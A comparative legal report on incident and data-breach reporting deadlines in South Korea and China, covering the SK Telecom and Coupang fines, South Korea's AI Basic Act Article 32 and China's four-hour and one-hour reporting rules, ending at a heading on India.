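SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, found malicious code on its network at 23:20 on 18 April 2025. It reported the intrusion to KISA at 16:46 on 20 April, more than 41 hours later, and reported the leak to the PIPC on 22 April. The attackers had taken SIM card data belonging to about 23.2 million subscribers. On 2 May the PIPC urged the company to notify those subscribers without delay. SK Telecom told them on 9 May that their data might have leaked, but did not confirm this to them until 28 July.

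In August 2025 the PIPC imposed a penalty of 134.791 billion won (about $97 million), a record at the time (Choi, 2026, *PIPC Imposes Record Fine of Up to 625 Billion Won on Coupang*). The penalty was for poor security, and the PIPC added a fine of 9.6 million won (about $7,000) for the late notice.

Coupang and the authorities disagreed about when the reporting deadline began to run. Coupang's intrusion report said it learned of the problem at 22:52 on 18 November 2025. It filed the report at 21:35 the next day, which would have narrowly met the deadline. Investigators led by the Ministry of Science and ICT concluded in February 2026 that staff had told the company's security chief on the afternoon of 17 November, which made the report more than a day late. When a deadline runs from awareness, its start depends on who in the company has to be aware, and investigators may settle that months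 later from internal messages.

On 20 November, Coupang told about 4,500 customers that their data had been exposed. Nine days later it raised the number to 33.7 million. In early December the PIPC ordered it to send new notices that called the event a leak instead of an exposure. The PIPC's final count, in June 2026, was 37.5 million people. Daum News' *Coupang faces record-high fine of $409 million over last year's data breach* reports that investigators rejected the company's position that the exposure was limited.

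The PIPC fined Coupang 624.681 billion won. According to National Herald's *South Korea imposes record $410 million fine on Coupang over data breach*, 423.6 billion won of this was for the leak and 201.1 billion won was for collecting records of users' online activity without authorisation and for other privacy violations. A separate administrative fine was 16.8 million won (about $11,000). The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine* lists obstruction of the investigation among the violations. According to another Asia Business Daily report, the PIPC planned to file a complaint over deleted logs, and Coupang said it would take legal action of its own.

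Late notice therefore accounted for almost none of the money in either case. The large penalties are based on revenue and apply to weak security or unlawful collection, while the fine for late notice or a late report was capped at 30 million won when the PIPC decided these cases. A delay can still have further consequences if evidence is also missing. Coupang now faces a complaint over its logs as well as the fine.

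The Korea Times (2026) describes a debate over whether Coupang's fine was proportionate. People compared it with the much smaller fine for SK Telecom and the far lighter sanction for Duo, a matchmaking company that had leaked highly sensitive information. The gap with SK Telecom looks less stark if the 201.1 billion won for other violations is excluded, because Coupang's penalty for the leak was then about three times SK Telecom's instead of more than four times. The comparison with Duo is the stronger objection, because a penalty based on revenue can be small for a company with little income, however intimate its records are.

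KT's penalty, which PIPC (2026) announced in July, was 53.979 billion won.

### The new duty to warn of a possible leak

The National Assembly amended PIPA on 12 February 2026, and most of the changes took effect on 11 September. Coupang's fine therefore fell under the old rules.

The amendment raised the maximum penalty from 3 percent to 10 percent of total revenue, but only for certain cases. These include repeat violations and breaches affecting 10 million or more people, according to MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy rules take effect with tougher penalties* (2026), as well as leaks that follow a company's failure to obey a corrective order. Ko and colleagues add that in the first two cases, the company must also have acted with intent or gross negligence.

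According to The Asia Business Daily, the old 3 percent ceiling for Coupang was 1.3637 trillion won, which implies revenue of about 45.5 trillion won. A 10 percent ceiling would be roughly 4.5 trillion won, or $3 billion.

Companies that have invested in data protection can have their penalty cut by up to 40 percent, according to Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026). The PIPC has said it will apply the conditions for reductions strictly, according to the law firm newsletter Shin & Kim's *개정 「개인정보 보호법」 시행 및 추가 개정안 관련 동향* (2026). Under a change to the decree that took effect on 19 May, the PIPC now calculates fines using the previous year's revenue or the three-year average, whichever is higher, according to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 「예방 중심 개인정보 관리체계 전환 계획」 발표* (2026). This removes the leniency of the old average, which would have benefited fast-growing AI companies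 most.

Companies must now warn people when a leak is only possible, which is the more important change for notification. Ko and colleagues describe this as a duty to the people concerned that applies even if the company has not confirmed a breach. They link the 72-hour report to the regulator to the breach itself. The notice must now also tell people how to claim damages or use dispute resolution.

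The SK Telecom case shows why legislators wanted this rule. On 9 May, three weeks after it found the malware, the company sent a letter saying that data might have leaked. Under the new rule that letter would probably have been due in April, and the company could not have waited for a forensic report before sending it. The rule will also produce some false alarms, and people who receive several may stop reading the warnings.

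The new duty could matter a good deal for AI assistants, which may leak data without leaving a clear trace. If a security researcher shows the pharmacy that its assistant will print other customers' records on request, and the pharmacy has kept no chat logs, it cannot tell whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Before September, it could have waited for evidence, but now it has to decide whether an open flaw makes a leak "possible". A cautious company would warn its customers and start keeping logs, since a log showing no extraction is the best reason not to send a warning.

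The Network Act may also change. According to Shin & Kim's *정보통신망법 및 개인정보 보호법 개정안의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2026), a bill that cleared the National Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee in December 2025 provides for annual government assessments of large online companies' security.

### What Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires

Article 32 applies to high-performance AI. In *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, the technology reporter 김 (2026) explains that an AI system must meet all three conditions in the decree to qualify. Its developer must have used at least 10^26 operations in total to train it, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must be likely to have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

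The first condition is based on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, though some summaries mistakenly give it "per second". A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

A company in scope must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry's guidelines allow three months for this after the company determines that its AI qualifies, and one month for an update if a modification increases the risk, according to a summary by Eichen, a lawyer, for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

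The law covers foreign developers whose systems affect users in South Korea. Those without an office there must appoint a local representative if they had at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in total revenue in the previous year, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or an average of a million daily Korean users. The representative's tasks include submitting the Article 32 results, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Any company able to train at this scale will almost certainly meet at least one of these thresholds.

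### Does a single incident have a deadline?

The text of Article 32 of South Korea's AI law does not add a duty to report individual accidents. The article's first paragraph requires companies to build a monitoring and response system, and its second requires them to submit the results of that work. A company could do both without telling the ministry about a particular accident. The third paragraph leaves the practical details to a ministerial notice.

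The guidelines fill the gap by stating that a developer should report to the ministry within 24 hours of becoming aware of a safety incident, describe its initial response within seven days and report the resolution within 15 days. Eichen lists harmful or illegal outputs, unintended exposure of personal information, loss of control, and physical or social harm as examples of incidents. But Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes the document as a reference instrument that supports compliance with the law, so ignoring the deadlines would not break a legal rule.

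The draft notice would make the reporting steps binding. According to a software industry submission, BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a developer would have to send the ministry a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident. A response report would be due within seven days of the first report. A final report, giving the cause, the scale of harm and a plan to prevent a repeat, would be due within 15 days of the first report. If a developer learned of an incident at 09:00 on 1 June and used the full 24 hours, it would owe the response report by 9 June and the final report by 17 June.

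김 summarised the Article 32 duties on 14 November without mentioning any such deadline, which suggests that the ministry had not yet adopted the notice.

| | Personal data leak | Intrusion | AI safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | PIPA, Article 34 | Network Act, Article 48-3 | AI Basic Act, Article 32; deadlines only in guidelines and a draft notice |
| Who files | The company that controls the data | The online service provider | The developer of high-performance AI, or a company that substantially modifies one |
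| First report | 72 hours from learning of the leak | 24 hours from learning of the intrusion | 24 hours from awareness, not binding |
| Later reports | As new facts or victims emerge | 24 hours from confirming new facts | 7 and 15 days, not binding |
| Recipient | PIPC or KISA | Ministry of Science and ICT or KISA | Ministry of Science and ICT |

The draft defines a safety incident as a case in which, because of an AI malfunction or a similar cause, a risk to someone's life, body or fundamental rights "is actually realized" or serious harm to public safety arises. This definition excludes near misses, which Vietnam's statute arguably includes.

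BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants the ministry to narrow the definition further. It argues that South Korea's constitution protects so many fundamental rights, including privacy and property, that a company could not tell a reportable incident from an ordinary wrong answer. It also argues that companies may assess fewer risks if they must report every risk that materialises. This second objection is serious because the same companies decide which risks to assess. Limiting the duty to a list of specific harms, such as death or serious injury, would solve much of the problem, but it would also exclude most privacy and discrimination cases.

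BSA's complaint about the 24-hour deadline is less convincing. BSA contrasts it with the 15 days allowed under California's law for large AI developers, but by its own account California also requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. South Korean companies already have a 24-hour limit for reporting intrusions. The draft's 15-day deadline for a final report is harder to defend, because finding out why a large model behaved as it did can take much longer than tracing a hacker through server logs.

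BSA also points out that the draft does not specify whether the clock starts when a company suspects, reasonably believes or confirms that an incident has occurred. The Coupang dispute was mainly about a similar question, and the ministry could avoid another such dispute by adding one sentence to the final text.

Even if the ministry adopts the notice, a company might contest it. Article 32 lets the ministry specify how companies carry out their duties, and a duty to report each incident arguably goes further. BSA calls the reporting duty an "additional" obligation.

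### How many models are covered?

Article 32 probably covers a handful of models at most. Outsiders cannot check, because the article does not require the ministry to publish a list and developers rarely disclose how much computation they used. The second condition, that a model count as the most advanced technology, could also remove models over time. A model that met it in 2025 may no longer do so in 2027, although it is no safer than before and people may still be using it.

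The duty falls on the developer, so a pharmacy that runs its assistant on a covered model does not have to report incidents under Article 32. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, the model's developer might have to report it, but may never hear about the patient. BSA raises this point too, and asks that companies not have to report incidents they could not reasonably have known about. South Korean law has a separate category, high-impact AI, for AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare. Eichen writes that companies using such systems need incident response procedures and complaint channels, but the duties he lists for them do not include reporting to the ministry.

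A company can also become responsible for a model it did not build. The guidelines treat a firm as the developer if it substantially modifies a system, for example by retraining at least a third of its parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. The draft would count fine-tuning toward the 10^26 total. If a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another firm uses 10^25 more to adapt it, the laboratory stays below the threshold and has no duties to the ministry. The firm that adapted the model reaches the threshold and could take on every Article 32 duty, including assessing training data it has never seen.

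BSA asks the ministry to limit such a firm's duties to the risks its own modification creates. That is fairer to the firm, but in this example it would leave nobody responsible for the risks in the original model. The threshold creates this gap, because a model just below it is almost as risky as one just above it.

### Suspended fines and light enforcement

A month before the Act took effect, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves and had instead suspended fines for violations. The grace period lasts at least a year, so it cannot end before 22 January 2027. It covers investigations as well as fines, except in rare cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights.

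The fines reach at most 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations of training. According to the law firm Cooley, they cover failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Failing to report a safety incident is not on the list, so a company would be fined only if it ignored an order to correct the failure. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is a much stronger sanction.

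Supporters of a light approach make an economic argument and a practical one. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, made the economic argument in September, saying that a leading country can slow down but one still catching up should not choose to, and that South Korea also needs brakes that work (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*). The practical argument is that the rules are unfinished. The decree was finalized only weeks before the law took effect, the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the government's preparations in 2025 insufficient, and in March 2026 the ministry set up a working group to revise the Act. BSA argues that companies would waste effort preparing for duties that may soon change.

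Critics object to the delayed penalties and the narrow scope of the duties. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports the complaint that the government added no new fields to the list of sensitive uses and left out AI surveillance.

The economic argument applies poorly to Article 32 because the duty falls on the few companies with the most advanced models, most of them probably foreign, so it does little to slow Korean companies trying to catch up. The practical argument is stronger, because it is unreasonable to punish companies for missing a deadline that the government has not yet made law. But it supports delaying only the fines, not the reports. The ministry is deciding what counts as an incident with few examples, and early reports that carried no penalty would supply more.

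안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend the Act proposed in the National Assembly between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from the opposition politician Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Others would relax the rules on labelling AI-generated content. None of the bills that 안 describes would set a deadline for reporting an incident.

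## Why must some incidents in China be reported within four hours, or one?

China sets short deadlines for some incidents because the reports are meant to warn the state of threats to national security, public order and the economy. Under its National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, an ordinary company has four hours to report a serious incident and an operator of critical information infrastructure has one, compared with South Korea's 24 hours for intrusions. The thresholds are correspondingly high, and most leaks fall below them. Smaller leaks of personal data come under a separate law with no threshold and no fixed number of hours. China's AI rules add a duty to report illegal content, but they do not appear to require a report when an AI system injures someone.

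### Who receives the reports

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the reporting system. It also polices online content, enforces the data protection law and writes most of the rules for AI services. A company in China may therefore deal with one regulator on matters that Vietnam splits between two ministries, though the police and its industry regulator may also want reports.

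In the questions and answers published with the Measures, the CAC says that prompt reports help the authorities contain an incident before it spreads. It also says that existing law already required companies to report "according to regulations", so regulations were needed. Finally, it points to mandatory reporting in the United States, the European Union, Australia and India. Those examples support having a duty to report but give little support for a four-hour limit, since even India allows six hours.

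Security concerns probably explain more of the reason for the short deadlines. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, cites Yan Hanbing, an engineer at the national computer emergency response centre, on persistent attacks by well-resourced hacking groups on key Chinese institutions. If the same group is attacking several power companies, the authorities want to know while the attack is still under way.

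The Measures therefore set deadlines for officials as well as companies. In the two most serious categories of incident, whoever receives the first report must pass it up to the national level.

| Who has the incident | First report | Officials' deadline for passing it on | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour, to the authority protecting that sector and to the police | 30 minutes, to the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | 1.5 hours |
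| Central government and state bodies | 2 hours, to their own department's cyberspace office | 1 hour, to the national CAC | 3 hours |
| Everyone else | 4 hours, to the provincial CAC | 1 hour, to the national CAC | 5 hours |

The 30-minute deadline applies only to officials, and it starts when they receive an infrastructure operator's report. Press reports have confused it with the deadlines for operators. *China slaps 1-hour deadline on reporting serious cyber incidents* (Dissent, 2025) quotes an article in The Register that gives network operators 60 minutes to report serious incidents and 30 minutes to report the worst. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, makes the same mistake in its table of deadlines.

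The one-hour figure for ordinary companies comes from the CAC's 2023 draft, which gave every operator one hour, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* (2025). The final text relaxed this to four hours.

### Which companies and events the Measures cover

A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Zhong Lun notes that Chinese law defines a network as almost any system of connected computers that handles information, so companies in every industry are likely to qualify. Morgan Lewis (2025) adds that the Measures cover both foreign and domestic companies. The pharmacy is a network operator because it runs a website, and so is the software firm that hosts its assistant.

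Article 12 defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data or business applications in it, and that has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error, a software or hardware defect, or a natural disaster, so an AI system that deletes a production database by mistake can cause a cybersecurity incident without any attacker. The June overdose does not count because it harmed no system or data.

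### The four levels

An annex to the Measures sorts incidents into four levels: particularly major, major, relatively major and general. Some English translations call the third level "significant" or even "major", so the thresholds are a safer guide than the names. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) and AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) set out the main thresholds.

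| Measure | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal data leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | RMB 5 million (about $700,000) | RMB 20 million (about $2.8 million) | RMB 100 million (about $14 million) |
| Critical infrastructure stops entirely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Critical infrastructure loses its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
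| Disruption to essential services such as water, power or transport | 100,000 people, or 30 percent of a city-level region | 1 million people, or 50 percent of a city-level region | 10 million people, or 50 percent of a province |
| Illegal content on a hacked website | 10,000 views or 1,000 shares | 100,000 views or 10,000 shares | 1 million views or 100,000 shares |

An incident reaches a level if it meets any one of that level's thresholds. It can also qualify by posing some other serious threat to national security or the public interest. The website thresholds depend on whose site is affected. According to JETRO, a company's own site counts at the relatively major level, while the highest level covers provincial government sites, central news sites and the largest platforms.

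Legal guides disagree on how long an infrastructure outage must last before it has to be reported. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and JETRO give minimums of 30 minutes for a full stop and two hours for a loss of main functions, while Latham & Watkins, AnJie Broad and two other firms give 10 and 30 minutes. The longer figures may be left over from the draft, but infrastructure operators should plan for the shorter ones either way.

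The guides also differ on leaks of "important data" and "core data". Important data is a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and core data is a stricter category above it. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) treats any leak of important data as at least relatively major, and any loss of core data as at least major. Zhong Lun and others describe a narrower test, under which the leak must also pose a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability. Their version follows the wording of the annex more closely, but four hours leaves little time to argue that a leak of important data poses no such threat.

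The most important disagreement is over whether the four-hour deadline applies to general incidents. Latham & Watkins concludes that it does. JETRO, Zhong Lun, Morgan Lewis and Mayer Brown limit the deadline to relatively major incidents and above, and Article 4 supports them. In China Law Library's English translation of the Measures, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the operator first grades the incident and then reports it if it falls in one of the top three levels.

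### Three incidents, classified

The pharmacy's March leak of 4,000 customers' records probably counts as harm to data in a business application. The pharmacy does not run critical infrastructure, so it would have four hours to report if the leak met any threshold. But 4,000 people is 0.4 percent of the one-million threshold, the response is unlikely to cost RMB 5 million, and a single pharmacy's customer file is unlikely to contain important data. The incident is general, so the Measures do not require a report, although South Korea would require one for a single leaked prescription.

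Suppose a Shanghai company sells an AI companion app. At 22:00 on a Sunday, an engineer sees someone offering the app's chat records for sale online. The company confirms at 23:30 that the sample is genuine, and at 01:00 on Monday that the file covers 1.2 million people. The incident counts as "relatively major" because it affects more than 1 million but fewer than 10 million people. The company must report it to the Shanghai office of the CAC within four hours, and also to the police, because the seller is probably committing a crime.

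Suppose an AI system helps balance supply and demand for a regional electricity company that the authorities have designated as critical infrastructure. At 09:00 a faulty update completely stops the control system, and staff notice immediately. A software defect counts as an incident even without an attack. Once the stoppage has lasted ten minutes, the incident is relatively major, and the company should report it to the authority that protects the sector and to the police by 10:00, one hour after staff noticed. If the system is still down at 10:00, the incident becomes major, and those authorities then have half an hour to inform the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. If the fault cuts electricity to 100,000 people, the incident is relatively major whether or not the company counts as critical infrastructure.

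An incident can also change level quickly. If a company finds 900,000 affected accounts at midnight, it has a general incident. If it finds another 150,000 in the morning, the incident becomes reportable. Neither the annex nor the published guides explain whether the four hours then start from the second discovery.

### When the four hours start

The companion app's deadline depends on what the company must know before the clock starts. If the clock starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, the report is due at 02:00 on Monday. DLA Piper (2025) reads the rule this way, and Latham & Watkins consider this reading likely, although they find that the Measures don't specify the starting point. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer count from when the company identifies a qualifying incident. On that reading, the clock would start at 01:00, when the company counted the victims, and the report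 would be due at 05:00.

Clifford Chance (2025) counts the four hours from when the incident occurs. Taken literally, this would be impossible to obey when a company discovers the incident more than four hours later. If the thief copied the chat records on Thursday, the company missed the deadline before anyone knew about the theft.

The four hours probably start when the operator becomes aware of the incident, because China Law Library's translation of Article 4 has operators grade an incident "upon becoming aware" of it. The grading then happens within the four hours, so a company cannot extend the deadline by taking a long time over it. This is much stricter than Vietnam's rule for AI incidents, which probably lets a company confirm the facts first.

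### What to report, and where

Article 7 lists what the report must contain:

- the organisation's name and the systems involved
- the time, place, type and level of the incident, its effects, the measures taken and, for ransomware, the amount, method and date of the demand
- how the incident may develop and what further harm it could cause
- a first analysis of the cause
- leads for tracing the attacker, including routes of attack and vulnerabilities
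- planned next steps and any request for help
- how the organisation has preserved the scene

If the company cannot establish the cause, effects or likely development in time, it can send the first two items and add the rest later. But the second item includes the incident's level, so the company needs at least an estimate of how many people or how much money is involved to complete even this shorter report.

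The draft Measures gave companies 24 hours to supply details missing from the first report. China Law Library's translation still contains that limit, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer confirms that the final Measures dropped it and require only a timely supplement. However, according to AnJie Broad's translation of the CAC's official form, a company that cannot determine these details within four hours must supplement its report within 72 hours of the first one. A limit on the form is a weaker kind of rule than an article of the Measures, but a company would be unwise to rely on that difference.

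Once the company has finished handling the incident, it has 30 days to submit a full review of causes, response, harm, responsibility and lessons. The draft allowed five working days. The extra time is useful when an AI system fails, because the cause may take weeks to find.

Companies can report through the 12387 hotline, a website, email, fax, or an account or mini-program on WeChat, China's main messaging app. AnJie Broad found that the website offered only the top three levels, which suggests that the CAC does not expect reports of general incidents. The WeChat form that JETRO reproduces also includes "general" and "other", so a company can report a smaller incident voluntarily.

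Article 5 requires operators to oblige firms that provide security, maintenance or similar services, by contract, to tell them promptly about any incident and help them report it. If the companion app's cloud host waited until the next working day to mention an intrusion, the company would struggle to meet a four-hour deadline. Article 6 also encourages any organisation or individual to report serious incidents, so a supplier, security researcher or employee could report one to the CAC before the company does.

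### Penalties, and the reward for prompt reports

The Measures set no fines of their own and refer to the penalties in other laws. Since 1 January 2026, the most direct penalty provision has been Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which penalizes breaches of the general duty to report incidents in Article 27. Under the old law, as the Beijing police's penalty scale shows, an ordinary operator that failed in its security duties first received a warning and an order to correct the failure. The police could fine it RMB 10,000 to 100,000 only if it refused to comply or if harm followed.

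The amended law lets the authorities fine a company for the violation itself, with larger fines if harm follows. If the consequences are especially serious, such as a mass data leak, the new maximum is RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) for a company and RMB 1 million for a responsible individual, according to JETRO. For an ordinary operator, the new maximum is 100 times the old one.

If personal data is involved, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover in grave cases. AnJie Broad describes this as the theoretical maximum for failing to report. The CAC seems very unlikely to impose it for lateness alone, which did not bring large fines in South Korea either. But the Measures call for heavier penalties when late, false or concealed reporting leads to serious harm, and individual managers can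 face them too.

Prompt reporting can also reduce or remove a penalty. Under Article 11, a company qualifies if it had reasonable protection in place, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the draft required only best efforts to reduce the harm. Because the final text requires an actual reduction, a company that took every sensible step and still lost the data may get less credit than one that limited the harm through luck.

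This leniency is an incentive to report, but DLA Piper warns that a report can lead officials to examine other matters, such as whether the company has completed the mandatory grading of its systems' security, has consent for the data it holds, and sends data abroad lawfully. The firm advises a careful internal assessment before filing. That is reasonable when a company is considering whether to report a general incident voluntarily, but the four-hour deadline for a relatively major incident leaves little time for it.

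Public examples of penalties for late reports under the Measures are hard to find, so it is not yet clear how strictly the CAC enforces the four-hour limit. The authorities penalised the fashion house Dior after a leak of customer data at its Shanghai branch in May 2025, but the penalty came before the Measures took effect and had nothing to do with late notice. Cybersecurity Help's *China mandates one-hour reporting for major cybersecurity incidents*, citing the South China Morning Post, attributes the fine to the illegal transfer of customer data overseas.

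### Personal data has no minimum number

The Measures don't cover the pharmacy's leak, but Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law does. It applies when personal information is leaked, altered or lost, or may be. It sets no threshold, so in principle a leak of one person's address counts.

The controller must take remedial measures immediately and notify the authorities and the people concerned. The notice must cover the kinds of information involved, the cause, the possible harm, what the controller has done, what people can do to protect themselves, and how to contact the controller.

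In the version that JETRO quotes, "immediately" applies to the remedial measures, and the duty to notify has no time limit of its own, though summaries often describe it as a duty of immediate notice. A company that needed two days to identify its customers before writing to them could argue that it had complied, but that would be harder to argue if the customers lost money on the first day.

The controller need not tell individuals about a breach if its measures have effectively prevented harm. It must still report the breach to the authorities, who can overrule its decision and order it to notify individuals. If a security researcher found the flaw in the pharmacy's assistant, saw the records and deleted them, and the logs show no other extraction, the pharmacy could reasonably decide not to tell its customers. If an unknown visitor took the records, it would have to tell them, because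 fixing the assistant would not make the prescriptions private again.

DLA Piper say that duties under other laws to report leaks affecting fewer than a million people remain, although the Measures do not specify how to report general incidents. A company might argue instead that the Measures, which implement Article 57 among other laws, also limit it, so that these smaller leaks need no report. DLA Piper's reading is stronger, because a regulator's measures rank below a statute and cannot cancel a duty it imposes. This leaves companies with a practical problem, because the statute requires a report but the reporting system is designed for much larger incidents. AnJie Broad suggest that cautious companies report general incidents until the CAC clarifies the point.

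Other laws extend the duty beyond personal data. Article 29 of the Data Security Law requires a company to fix any data security incident immediately, tell users promptly and report to the authorities. Industry regulators also have their own schemes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's emergency plan for data security incidents has four levels, like the Measures, but it covers harm to the lawful rights of individuals and organisations as well as harm to the state. It also covers the illegal use of data, which could include training a model on industrial data without permission. Zhong Lun mentions further rules for the securities industry and medical institutions.

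### Twenty-four hours for a flaw that nobody has exploited

The Network Data Security Management Regulations took effect on 1 January 2025. They require a company that finds a security defect, vulnerability or other risk in its network products or services to report it within 24 hours if it threatens national security or the public interest. ADVANT Beiten's *China* (2025) stresses that this duty applies even if the threat has not materialised.

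The longer deadline makes sense because a flaw is less urgent than an attack. A company can face both this deadline and the one in the Measures over the same problem. Suppose an AI company finds at 09:00 on a Tuesday that outsiders can make its model reveal other customers' files, and that the customers include several government departments. If the flaw threatens the public interest, the company must report it by 09:00 on Wednesday. If the company discovers at 15:00 on Tuesday that someone has used the flaw to take important data, and the leak meets the Measures' threshold, a second report is due by 19:00 that day.

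The duty comes closer than any other Chinese reporting deadline to covering AI near misses, at least those that involve security. It could cover others too, depending on what counts as a defect. A model that gives dangerous medical advice is defective in the ordinary sense, and if millions of people use it, the public interest is plausibly at stake. But the examples in the published summaries are security defects and vulnerabilities, so a company that did not report bad advice would have a good defence.

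### What the AI rules add

The clearest reporting duty in an AI rule covers illegal content. Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. If it discovers users exploiting the service for illegal activities, it must restrict or cut off their access, keep the records, and report them. These duties are binding but have no deadline in hours and no minimum scale.

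Under Chinese law, illegal content includes calls to subvert the state, violent and obscene material, and false and harmful information. A cautious provider might therefore report the blood-thinner advice as false and harmful. But the authorities mainly use these provisions to control what circulates online, and the regulations do not mention injuries. A provider would probably comply with Article 14 if it reported an illegal political joke the day it appeared but never told anyone about the patient in hospital.

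The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added the law's first provision on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, developing ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. JETRO describes it as a statement of principle that places no direct obligation on companies. The amendment affects AI companies more through its higher fines, because they are network operators.

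In April 2026 the CAC and four other national bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which have applied since 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. The companion app is the typical case. The pharmacy's assistant is outside the rules because it offers customers no lasting relationship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the obligations as content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users. The summary includes no deadline for reporting harm to a user, although such services can cause harm that leaves no trace in a server log.

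China's AI rules rely much more on checks before launch. The law firm Han Kun's survey *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) lists algorithm filings with the authorities and security assessments for services that can shape public opinion. Ten government departments added an ethical review procedure in April 2026, according to another Han Kun article, on human-like AI (2026). These checks can stop a dangerous product from reaching the public, but the regulator learns little from them about what happens afterward.

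Guidance from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, comes closest to a general scheme for AI incidents. TC260 consulted on a draft for only two weeks in December 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* describes the draft's aim as helping generative AI providers prepare for, grade and respond to incidents. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the final guide to 15 September 2025, four days after the CAC issued the Measures.

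China's emergency-response guide for AI services sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It grades severity by how important the AI service and its data are and how serious the business losses are, among other criteria. The Measures rely mainly on numbers that can be checked, such as people affected, money lost and minutes of disruption. The guide's criteria may suit AI services better, since an incident can be serious long before it affects a million people, but they also leave more to the company's judgment.

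The guide does not bind anyone. TC260's foreword to a later guide (2026) describes the series as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. The guide may still matter in a dispute, because a company seeking leniency under Article 11 has to show that it followed an emergency plan, and a plan based on TC260's guide would be easier to defend than an improvised one. In August 2026, China's industry ministry and other Chinese bodies submitted a revised draft on managing security incidents in generative AI services to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications (ITU, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI*, 2026).

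| Rule | Binding on companies? | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident Reporting Measures (2025) | Yes | A cybersecurity incident at the relatively major level or above | 4 hours; 2 for central state bodies; 1 for critical infrastructure |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 57 | Yes | An actual or possible leak, alteration or loss of personal data | None in hours |
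| Network Data Security Management Regulations | Yes | A flaw that threatens national security or the public interest | 24 hours |
| Generative AI measures (2023), Article 14 | Yes | Illegal content, or illegal use of the service | None in hours |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | No direct duty | None | None |
| Human-like AI measures (2026) | Yes | No incident report among the main duties | None |
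| TC260 emergency response guide (2025) | No | Ten categories of incident | Guidance only |

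## What has to be reported in India before and after May 2027?

Until 13 May 2027, a company in India that suffers a leak or an attack must notify one body, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), within six hours of noticing it. From that date, it must also notify the new Data Protection Board and every person whose data is involved, however small the breach. Neither duty applies when an AI system injures someone without a leak or attack, and India has no AI statute.

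### Six hours from noticing

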